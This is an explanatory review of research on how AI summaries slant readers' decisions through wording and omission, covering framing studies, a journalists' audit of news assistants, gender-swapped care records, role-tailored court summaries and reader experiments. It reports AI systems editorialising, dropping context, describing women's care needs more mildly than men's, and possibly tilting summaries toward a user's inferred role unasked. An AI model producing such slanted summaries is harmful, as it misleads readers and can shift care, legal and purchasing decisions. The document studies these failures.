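Models can also change their open advice when the same odds are worded differently. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. One version of each scenario gave the chance of success ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") and the other gave the chance of failure. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers changed between versions in 32.4%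 of cases. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording, while reversals between yes and no made up only 0.63% of cases. In a smaller test with three of the models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer only 7% of the time, so random variation can't explain most of the effect.

Human annotators who didn't know which wording the model had seen also rated answers to the failure wording as more directive, at 3.55 compared with 3.23 on a five-point scale. A source that reports failures could therefore lead an assistant to advise more firmly against something, even though the odds are the same.

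Reasoning models may be less affected by wording, but the evidence conflicts. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found them largely insensitive to it in choices between gambles. But GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 33.4% of cases in Zhang and colleagues' test. Some of the disagreement may arise because one test asked for a choice between two options and the other allowed "uncertain".

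Models may still have learned the human pattern. They train on text by people who mention whatever exceeds their expectations, so a model might write "improved" more often when a drug does better than the alternatives. Researchers could check this with a version of the dice experiment, keeping the drug's result at 45%, setting the placebo result at 35% in some reports and 55% in others, and counting how often the model writes "improved". Nobody seems to have published such a test.

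There also seems to be no direct test of whether readers draw these inferences from an AI system's wording. One reason to expect that they do is that the participants who judged the basketball player read a paragraph on a screen with no named author, and still drew different conclusions from "made" and "missed". Most of them were probably unaware of doing so, and readers can't easily stop making an inference they don't notice, even if they learn that a machine wrote the sentence. But people who think of an assistant as a kind of calculator may read less into its wording. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same sentence, attributed to a doctor for one group and to an AI system for the other.

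If readers do apply the habit to models, and the model's wording doesn't reflect the merits of the drug, the fourth step of the argument fails. The patient is acting on a recommendation that nobody made, though it would be harsh to call them irrational, because they are using a rule that works well with people.

### Misleading on purpose and by habit

People can also exploit the rule. In 2017, Todd Rogers and colleagues studied "paltering", the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a company's sales have grown for ten years, but the owner expects no growth next year. If a buyer asks about next year and the owner replies that sales have grown steadily for a decade, the owner is paltering. Rogers and colleagues distinguish this from lying by omission, which is passively failing to mention something, and from stating a falsehood. In their studies of negotiation,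 people who paltered tended to defend themselves by saying they had told the truth, while the people they misled cared about the false impression.

A sales representative who knows that rival drugs help 70% of patients is paltering if they tell a doctor "45% improved" to make their drug seem good. A nurse who uses the same words out of habit is not paltering, though the listener may draw the same conclusion. The cases differ in who is to blame and what would prevent that conclusion.

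The intention to mislead may belong to someone other than the AI system. If a pharmacy instructs its assistant to report only success rates, the pharmacy is paltering through the assistant. More often, there may be no such intention. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that when news summaries were more frightening than their articles, the usual causes were condensed claims and weaker hedging, both of which can result from shortening a text. An investigator could expose the pharmacy by reading its instructions, but would have to compare many summaries with their sources to find a slant that nobody intended.

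### Both wordings, and a comparison

A natural objection is that no wording is neutral. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who communicates has to choose what to say, what to leave out and how to say it. If every choice hints at a recommendation, it seems unfair to fault a summary for making one.

But a summariser can avoid choosing between the two wordings in version D by writing that 54 of 120 people reported less pain and 66 did not. One figure still has to come first, but the reader can infer much less from the order.

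Stating both probabilities in the prompt works well on models. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same share as changed when a single prompt was repeated. Telling the models to work out the missing probability themselves reduced it only to 22.8%. The researchers caution that consistent advice can still be bad.

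The evidence on people is less clear. In 2002 Armstrong and colleagues asked 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia about a hypothetical preventive operation, showing each person survival curves, mortality curves or both. People who saw only mortality curves were less likely to choose the operation than either of the other groups. Showing both curves therefore removed the discouraging effect of showing mortality alone, but led to much the same choices as showing survival alone.

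The basketball ratings support the same conclusion. Students who read both "made 40%" and "missed 60%" gave an average rating of about 5, close to the 4.93 from those who read only "made", although the first group had also received an estimate of typical performance. Leong and colleagues cite earlier research by Kreiner and Gamliel that found fairly favourable ratings when people saw both wordings. Giving both does not put readers halfway between the two, but halfway would not necessarily be the right place for them.

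Absolute numbers prevent exaggeration by ratio, but a summary can use them and still mention only the successes, as in "54 of 120 people improved". In the back-pain trial, 29% more people improved on the drug than on placebo, or ten more in every hundred. Four and a half times as many people stopped because of side effects, or about six more in every hundred. A summary that gave the benefit as a ratio and the harm as a difference would favour the drug, and the reverse would favour refusing it, even though every figure would be correct. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues found that people judge a reduction in risk to be larger, and find it more persuasive, when they see it in relative terms.

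Readers given both wordings and absolute numbers still need to know what result to expect. The students who received estimates of typical performance all saw the same balanced description of the player, but their ratings differed by a point because the estimates differed. A patient who reads "45% improved" can work out that 55% did not, but not how many people improve without the drug. The trial report has that figure, so a summary could say that 45 in every hundred people on the drug reported less pain and 55 did not, compared with 35 and 65 on placebo. For someone choosing between this drug and another, the summary would also need to say that the report gives no results for other drugs.

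## Slant and omission measured in AI summaries

A summary can favour one side through its wording, like version D of the back-pain example, or through what it leaves out, like version E. Researchers have counted both in the output of real systems by comparing the text with the source it cites, a human summary, or a second AI summary of an almost identical record. The meaning of their figures depends largely on which comparison they used.

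### News answers checked by journalists

The largest count comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. On each of several criteria, they rated a response as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

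One criterion was editorialisation, which the EBU defines as "adding words into a response implying a point of view or value judgement" that the cited source does not contain. This is close to an unmarked judgement, although the study counted it only where readers might attribute the view to the broadcaster. Of the 2,221 responses that referred to their organisation's reporting, the journalists found significant editorialisation in 141 (6%) and lesser issues in another 305, so about one response in five contained some editorialising.

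| Share of responses with significant issues | Editorialisation | Opinion given as fact | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Copilot | 3% | 6% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| Gemini | 11% | 6% | 13% |
| All four | 6% | 6% | 14% |

Some of the additions were adjectives, and others were recommendations. ChatGPT wrote that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. In a response to the German broadcaster ARD, Gemini wrote that "a drastic and rapid reduction of these emissions to zero is necessary" and named ARD's news programme as a source, without linking to any report. Many climate scientists would agree with that statement, but a reader would think ARD's newsroom had taken a position on climate policy.

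Editorialisation rates ranged from 2% to 15% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 100 relevant responses, so chance would probably produce a range of roughly 2% to 12% even if the underlying rate were the same everywhere. Differences between languages, or between strict and lenient journalists, could explain the rest.

Missing context was more than twice as common as editorialisation. Copilot had the highest rate of missing context, probably because its answers were the shortest, according to the Swedish broadcaster SVT. In one case, Copilot cited an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them.

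In the most instructive example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024, which is 11%. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. The EBU treats this as missing context, but the word "analyzed" also makes the sentence false, so a good faithfulness checker might catch it. If ChatGPT had instead written that researchers recorded 219 disasters and found that climate change had intensified 25 of them, the sentence would have been true, but most readers would still infer a rate of 11%.

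These percentages do not show how often assistants slant a summary of a document that a user supplies, because the assistants were answering questions from sources they chose themselves by searching the web. Some of the questions, such as "Should I worry about the bird flu?", also invited an opinion. The main problem with the replies to those is that the reader can't tell whose opinion they give. The study also had no human-written answers for comparison. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported words in most of the BBC journalists' sentences they examined, so human writers probably editorialise sometimes too. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want more control over how AI companies use their reporting.

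The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of responses with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the share with significant gaps in context fell from 22% to 13%. Editorialisation also fell. The results improved even though the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, but the second round probably had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

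No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July. The nearest thing to an update may be the three audits that Jordaan (2026) describes in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*. All three found that chatbots could get the facts right and still go wrong on context and judgement. The models behind the EBU's figures, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now several generations old.

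### Framing in one-sentence news summaries

Unlike the EBU study, *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined systems that were given one article at a time to summarise. It collected 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. The newest were GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and LLaMA, and many were much older. Each summary was meant to be a single sentence, so the system had to pick out the story's main point.

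Pastorino and Moosavi called a summary "framed" if it presented the article through an identifiable interpretation, for example by using selective emphasis, evaluative words or blame. Three OpenAI models labelled each summary as framed or not, and the majority decided. To check the majority labels, a linguistics expert labelled 320 randomly chosen summaries and consulted a second expert when in doubt. The agreement score between the majority labels and the expert's labels was 0.616, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such a subjective question, but a fair number of the majority labels were still wrong.

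The researchers used the expert's labels to correct for those mistakes. Of the summaries that the jury had called framed, the expert agreed about 77.8%. Of those it had called not framed, the expert considered 16.3% framed after all. Each summary therefore counts as 0.778 or 0.163 of a framed summary, depending on the jury's label, and a system's framing rate is the average. If the jury labels a share p of a system's summaries as framed, then

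framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p) = 0.163 + 0.615 × p.

Since p lies between 0 and 1, the corrected rate always lies between 16.3% and 77.8%, even for a system that framed no stories or all of them. The correction also shrinks every difference between systems to about three-fifths of its original size, without changing their order. The correction would be accurate for a group of summaries that resembled the 320 as a whole, but framing was more common in some systems' output than in others', so the same two weights cannot be right for every system.

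The formula narrows the gap between topics. The BBC's own summary sentences had framing rates of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science, a gap of 22 points. The formula implies that the jury originally labelled about 60% and 24% of these sentences as framed, a gap of about 36 points. Nearly all the most capable systems had higher rates than the BBC in political news, and many also did in health and science, where readers might expect the plainest reporting.

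Larger models generally framed more than small ones, although within families of related models the larger ones framed slightly less. Pastorino and Moosavi suggest that small models framed less overall partly because their summaries were too poor to have a clear interpretation that could be detected. Models trained further on BBC summaries framed less, by 8 to 19 percentage points, and Pastorino and Moosavi conclude that training may matter more than size.

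A more basic problem is that the labels describe the summary, not what the system changed from the article. The paper's main example concerns a study of mislabelled meat in South Africa. The BBC's sentence reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat had been sold as burgers and sausages, while one system described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". The word "scandal" is clearly an evaluation, but if the article itself called the affair a scandal, the system only repeated it.

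A system could have a higher rate than the BBC without adding any framing itself. The BBC's sentences are the opening lines of the articles, and a journalist may have kept the opening neutral and put the criticism further down, where a system that draws on the whole article could pick it up. The study therefore measures how often summaries contain framing. The research on cognitive bias mentioned earlier comes closer to measuring how often a system adds it, and found that most models changed the source's framing in only about 15% of summaries.

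### The same care record for a man and a woman

One way to separate a system's influence on a summary from its source's is to change a detail in the source that shouldn't matter and see whether the summary changes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with the records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Social workers had briefly described each person's needs, and some councils now use language models to summarise such notes.

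The study had five steps:

1. Rickman selected portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.
2. A language model, Llama 3, corrected the spelling and then produced a second version of each text with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "her flat" became "his flat".
3. Software compared the two versions, and Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in length, leaving 617 pairs.
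4. Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, which made 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and two older ones, BART and T5.
5. Rickman compared the summaries of the male and female versions for tone, topics and individual words.

The test relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness. In simplified form, a model is fair in this sense if, for every possible summary s,

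P(s | record about Mr Smith) = P(s | the same record about Mrs Smith).

Rickman compared word counts because it is impossible to compare the probabilities of every possible summary. Each health problem appears equally often in both versions of a record. If health problems appear more often in the summaries of one version, the model must have introduced the difference.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the male and female versions on any measure, but Gemma showed many. Gemma's summaries of the male versions contained 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "complex", usually to describe a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women, typically to describe how well they were managing despite their impairments.

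| Gemma's summary of the male version | Gemma's summary of the female version |
|---|---|
| He is "unable to access the community" | "Despite her mobility issues and memory problems", she "is able to manage her daily activities" |
| A hospital treated him for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | She had a fall and "subsequent health complications" |
| He has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent" |

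These differences matter because councils allocate care by need. A manager who read only the right-hand column would see a weaker case for sending help, although the person's needs were the same. Those summaries don't recommend leaving Mrs Smith to cope alone, but they make that look more reasonable than the record does.

A test for invented facts would have missed almost all of this. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary mentioned a condition that was not in the record. The differences in diagnoses therefore came mainly from conditions left out of the women's summaries. The differences in wording are harder to judge, because the comparison cannot show which version is closer to the truth. "Complex" is an evaluation, and Gemma's summaries may have exaggerated the men's problems as well as playing down the women's.

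Gemma also often began a woman's summary with "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" where the man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Under a tight length limit, this opening takes space that could have gone to a diagnosis. This may explain some of the omissions, although the gender difference in tone did not depend significantly on the length limit.

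The tone measurements were unreliable. Rickman dropped one of three automatic tone detectors because it gave different scores to original records that differed only in gender. The other two agreed that Gemma was more positive about women, but their scores correlated at only 0.09, and they disagreed about whether longer summaries were more positive or more negative. The word counts are better evidence, partly because anyone can check the words.

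The overall differences of 5% and 8% are more modest than the paired examples, which are among the most striking. No social workers read the summaries, so nobody knows whether they would have offered Mrs Smith less care. The two newer models were small by the standards of 2024, and a good result for one of them may not carry over to other texts. Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

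### Court decisions summarised for different lawyers

The person asking can also influence what a summary emphasises. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3, summarise 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court, half of them criminal cases and half private disputes. For each criminal case, the models wrote one summary with no role specified, one for a judge, one for a prosecutor and one for a defence lawyer. In private disputes, the two parties' lawyers replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer.

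The prompts for advocates did more than change the viewpoint. The judge's prompt called for impartiality, and the prosecutor's for attention to evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. The defence lawyer's prompt called for a summary of the arguments that supported the client, the facts behind them, and rebuttals of likely objections, so the user had requested a one-sided result.

Other AI models listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and checked which ones each summary included. From this the researchers calculated a favourability score:

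score = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included.

A score of 0 means that a summary treats both kinds alike. They did the same for the court's reasoning. The table gives the scores for criminal cases. The first number in each cell is based on GPT-4o's labels and the second on DeepSeek's.

| Summary written for | Facts | Court's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047, 0.048 | −0.044, −0.061 |
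| Judge | 0.026, 0.030 | −0.071, −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001, 0.019 | −0.093, −0.105 |
| Defence lawyer | 0.012, 0.041 | −0.025, −0.036 |
| Readers of a Swiss law blog (written by experts) | 0.012, 0.041 | −0.037, −0.062 |

Cho and colleagues describe the pattern in criminal cases as strong and consistent, but the differences for facts are small. The defence lawyer's summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, the same as in the experts' summaries on the blog. The plain request with no role produced the scores most favourable to the defence, and the researchers have only a tentative explanation for this. The reasoning scores fit the theory better, with a gap of about 7 points between the defence lawyer's summaries and the prosecutor's.

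Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three people with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. They judged all the summaries written for the defence to be favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of those that o1 wrote for prosecutors. The sample is tiny, and the readers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 for criminal cases. Still, the contrast with the fact scores suggests that most of the slant was in the arguments and their wording. The summaries that o1 wrote for defence lawyers averaged 670 words, twice as long as those it wrote with no assigned role. Yet the summaries written for advocates generally included fewer of the facts, so presumably much of the extra text was argument.

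A defence lawyer who asks for such a summary knows that it gives one side of the case, but a client or colleague to whom the lawyer forwards it may take it for a neutral account of the judgment. Cho and colleagues also worry that assistants will learn a user's role from earlier conversations and adapt their summaries without being told to, which they call "stakeholder drift bias". This would meet the conditions for unnoticed advice, because the user would not have asked for a one-sided summary. The study did not test for it, since it stated every role in the prompt.

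### Minority views among a thousand opinions

A summary of many people's opinions can be slanted by leaving some of them out. Governments increasingly receive more comments on their plans than officials can read. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, represent unusual opinions as well as common ones.

To test how well summaries represented minority views, the study asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion on tariffs and another 1,000 how AI was changing their lives. Each person also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The models then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question, and a separate scoring model rated how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained the scoring model on ratings from 3,600 people, who had each written an opinion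 and then judged a summary.

All 18 models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the human raters' five-point scale, and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to identify minorities whose opinions differed in content from the others, such as a comment linking tariffs to conversations about race. The average gap for these minorities was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers split the opinions at random into groups of the same sizes, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the larger gaps.

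The two definitions picked out almost entirely different people. Many of those who felt they were in a minority had written something ordinary, often with phrases like "I'm not sure", while those with unusual arguments generally didn't realise how rare their arguments were. The summaries represented both groups less well than other people, perhaps because hesitant opinions contain little to report and common arguments leave little room for rare ones.

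Some gap is unavoidable because a short summary can't mention each of 1,000 opinions, and giving more space to the views that more people hold represents those people better. That is reasonable if an official wants to know how popular a plan is. But the official may also want to know whether the plan has a flaw, and one shopkeeper may have spotted a problem that the other 999 people missed. The study included no summaries by human writers, who might also have left out the shopkeeper. The scorer's ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, much higher than that of general-purpose models. But the scorer could create a gap of its own if it tends to give unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary says, and the random split can't rule this out.

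The usual test of how well a model handles public comments compares its label for each comment, such as "supports" or "opposes", with a human's label. This test would not reveal a lost argument, a point *When Models Disagree* (2026) makes with 1,260 public comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. A model could get every label right and then sort the comments into themes that hide why people objected. Agencies do change proposed rules in response to comments, so the loss could affect the rule.

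### What each comparison can prove

These studies differ in what they held constant, and that limits what a difference can show.

| Study | What stayed the same | What differed | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | The questions | Assistants and the sources they found | The response goes beyond the source it cites, in a journalist's opinion |
| Pastorino and Moosavi | The collection of articles | Who or what wrote the summary | Some writers' summaries contain more framing than others' |
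| Rickman | The record, apart from gender | The person's gender | The model treats identical needs differently |
| Cho and colleagues | The court decision | The role and instructions in the prompt | The summary follows the request |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | The opinions and the summary | Whose opinion the scorer looks for | Some people's views are harder to find in the summary |

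Rickman's design best isolates the model's own contribution. The council's needs assessment should be the same for Mr Smith and Mrs Smith, so a difference shows that something went wrong without anyone having to decide what a perfect summary would contain. The legal study also kept the source the same, but the researchers changed the instructions, so differences between the summaries could reflect the model following instructions as it should. The other studies require someone to decide what counts as a value judgement, a frame or a well-represented opinion, and careful people disagree about all three.

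The EBU's approach covers the kind of answers that millions of people receive and can reveal slants that nobody thought to look for. However, journalists reported that checking a single response could take several hours.

The EBU's 6% is a share of responses, Gemma's 5% is a difference in word counts, and the 0.08 gap is a distance on a rating scale, so these figures can't be combined into one rate of slant. None of them measures how often a current assistant slants a summary of a document a user has pasted in.

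A swap can also only detect slants that depend on the detail swapped. Llama 3 treated men and women alike, but it could have played down everyone's health problems equally and still passed. Likewise, swapping "Mr Smith" for "Mrs Smith" would not reveal that a model left the side effects out of every summary of a drug trial.

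## Whether readers notice, and how their decisions change

How a slanted summary affects readers depends partly on whether they check the source, so counting slanted summaries doesn't measure their effect. Version E of the back-pain summary leaves out the side effects, and a patient can discover the omission only by comparing the summary with the trial report. Some patients may not have the report, and others may have it open in another window but never look at it.

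### How often people open the source

The best behavioural evidence comes from web searches. In 2025, Chapekis and Lieb of the Pew Research Center analysed 900 American adults' browsing from that March. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary on about 1% of the visits where one appeared.

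The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because the study was not an experiment and Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle. Many of those searches also needed no checking. But 1% is probably too high an estimate of how often people used the links to check a summary, because someone who opens a page may read it without comparing it with the summary. The Reuters Institute's survey suggested that people who use chatbots for news click through more often, but it relied on self-reports.

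There seem to be no comparable records for documents that users supply themselves. Someone who pastes a contract into a chat assistant has the source, but may well have asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

### Shoppers who saw only the summary

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, July 2025) measured how often a summary changes the tone of its source. The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (December 2025), added an experiment on whether such changes affect decisions.

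Seventy people read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, either in original customer reviews or in AI summaries that had turned neutral or negative reviews into positive ones. After reading a summary, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% after reading an original review, and they were willing to pay 4.5% more. The reported test statistic implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. The test treats these decisions as independent, which overstates the certainty, but the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain under a stricter analysis.

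UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that customers were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, readers of the summaries chose to buy about 60% more often. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* wrongly reported that the models hallucinated 60% of the time when users asked about the reviews. That figure comes from a separate test in which models judged whether news stories were true.

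The 32 points are not the average effect of an AI summary. According to UC San Diego, the researchers chose examples with extreme changes of framing. To see how unusual such examples are, one has to look at how often the tone changed at all. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. For n pairs of texts,

framing-change rate = (1/n) × Σ [label of source i ≠ label of summary i],

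where the bracket counts as 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The researchers used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. They tested four models at first and added Qwen and Gemma after peer reviewers asked about them.

| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
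| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 21.9% for the original four models and 26.4% for all six. The lower rates of about 15% therefore apply only to three of the models on product reviews. Most of these models are small, and none was among the strongest available when the final paper came out, so the rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

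The first version of the paper also gives the direction of the changes for the original four models. In product reviews, the most common shift was from positive to neutral, at 6% to 7% of reviews for three models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. Alessa and colleagues concluded that the models tended to play down praise, which is the opposite of what the headlines about buying suggest. The shifts used in the experiment, from neutral or negative to positive, made up only about 4% of each model's summaries. If only those summaries affected readers, and each had the full effect, buying across all reviews would rise on average by little more than one percentage point.

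Even the overall rates may be too high. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of texts, independently for each review and its summary, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed the tone. Labelling errors probably account for fewer differences than this, because a review and its summary are similar and would often get the same wrong label. Some mismatches with star ratings also occur because customers' comments don't fit their ratings. Still, rates of 14% to 16% are hard to distinguish from labelling errors.

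The experiment also compared distorted summaries with original reviews, not with faithful summaries. Part of the effect may come from summaries being shorter and tidier than customers' own accounts. In the discussion attached to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, one peer reviewer objected that the paper doesn't compare the models with human summarisers, who also change the tone. The researchers agreed that their study couldn't settle whether the models or human summarisers were worse.

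They also tried 18 remedies, with mixed results. The one that most reduced changed framing in product reviews made Llama-3-8B less likely to choose negative words. It cut the rate of changed framing from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that relied heavily on the opening of the review rose from 7% to 18%. Suppressing negative words may also misrepresent critical reviews. Summarising the beginning, middle and end separately improved coverage of the whole text but made the framing slightly worse. Telling the model to be an unbiased summariser helped a little with interviews but not with reviews.

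### How readers interpret a broad claim

Readers without the source also have to decide how far a generic claim extends, such as "The drug relieves chronic back pain". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether laypeople and scientists interpret such sentences in the same way. They showed 432 people 18 research findings, each in one of three wordings:

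- generic, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"
- past tense, such as "statins reduced the risk"
- hedged, with "might" or "the study suggests that".

Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each finding applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it in their thinking. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions in 50 runs each.

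Across all groups, readers rated findings as applying less widely when they were written in the past tense (by 0.36 points) or hedged (by 0.30) than when they were worded generically. The past tense raised credibility ratings very slightly, by 0.05 points, while hedging lowered them by 0.14. Summarisers who cautiously use the past tense, such as "relieved", therefore don't seem to lose readers' trust.

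Psychologists rated findings in the generic wording 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points less. This matters when experts review summaries for the public. A doctor who approves "the drug relieves chronic back pain" for a leaflet may read it as shorthand for a result in one trial, while patients may read it as a statement about people like them. The differences are modest, though, and participants rated single sentences rather than making decisions. The generic wording raised their stated willingness to read, share or use a finding by only 0.05 to 0.07 points.

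ChatGPT-5 rated the generic findings as even broader than laypeople did, by 0.25 points, and DeepSeek by 0.53. The past-tense coefficients compare the models with laypeople, so they do not by themselves support Peters and colleagues' statement that the models adjusted their ratings upwards for the past tense. Judging from the overall effect and the sizes of the groups, laypeople's ratings seem to have fallen by about a quarter of a point, so the models' ratings probably hardly changed. If the models treat "relieved" and "relieves" as equally broad, they may not keep the past tense when they summarise.

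In the study, human participants and AI models also chose the best wording for reporting a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the humans, 64% chose "this study suggests that" and 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek usually agreed with the humans.

### Shoppers who saw the reviews as well

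The best evidence that reading the source partly corrects the effect of a misleading summary comes from *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and edited each by hand to make a positive and a negative version. For instance, they changed "fast" autofocus to "slow". They then asked 278 Americans to imagine buying each product for a friend.

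All participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. The reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so they sometimes contradicted the summary. After each step, participants rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales.

On average, the summary shifted people's feelings about the product by 0.64 points in its own direction. Whether it came before or after the reviews made a large difference. In the researchers' model, a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when it came first and 0.6 when it came second, while a positive summary raised them by about 0.3 and 0.2. Positive summaries may have had less effect because people had just read the seller's description and already liked the product. When the summary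 and the reviews conflicted, people leaned towards the reviews, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." The reviews had much the same influence whether they came first or second, so they could correct an impression the summary had created.

Those figures suggest that people who check a summary against the reviews can catch errors, at least when the contradiction is obvious. Checking was easy here because participants were shown the reviews and had only four to read. A summary that said "slow" where every reviewer said "fast" is also much easier to catch than version E. Even then, the conflict seems to have troubled few people. About 81% said they had enough information when the summary and the reviews conflicted, compared with 89% when they agreed. That may be reasonable, since a dog leash is a minor purchase and four reviews can't prove that a summary of hundreds is wrong.

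Participants also tended to give the summaries less credit than their ratings implied. In about 28% of cases, the summary had moved a person's rating further than the reviews had, but the person ranked the reviews as more helpful. The reverse happened in about 5%. Wang and colleagues call the first pattern "unrecognized reliance", although a person can be swayed by a summary and still find the reviews more useful. If their interpretation is right, telling people to distrust AI won't help much, because these participants already said they distrusted it.

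### Doctors who check AI drafts

Doctors are a better test of careful checking because they have the patient's record and are responsible for what they sign. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied "hospital courses", the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during a stay. For 100 stays at NYU Langone Health in New York, it compared the courses written by the patients' own clinicians with drafts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

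Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read each record and three minutes to improve each draft, without knowing who or what had written it. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the clinicians' drafts. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and rated the AI-drafted ones as more complete, but also as containing more confabulations (false or invented details). The clinician-drafted version had fewer confabulations in 26% of the 200 comparisons and the AI-drafted one in 9.5%, with no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and many involved events in the wrong order.

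This doesn't show how often the editors missed an error. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the AI drafts may have had more to begin with. Subramanian and Rosner point out in their 2025 commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, that the editors also didn't know the patients, which may have made subtle errors harder to see. Researchers have to plant errors to measure misses directly. Biro and colleagues did so in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and 20 primary care doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. Those were messages rather than summaries, but checking a fluent draft against a record is a similar task.

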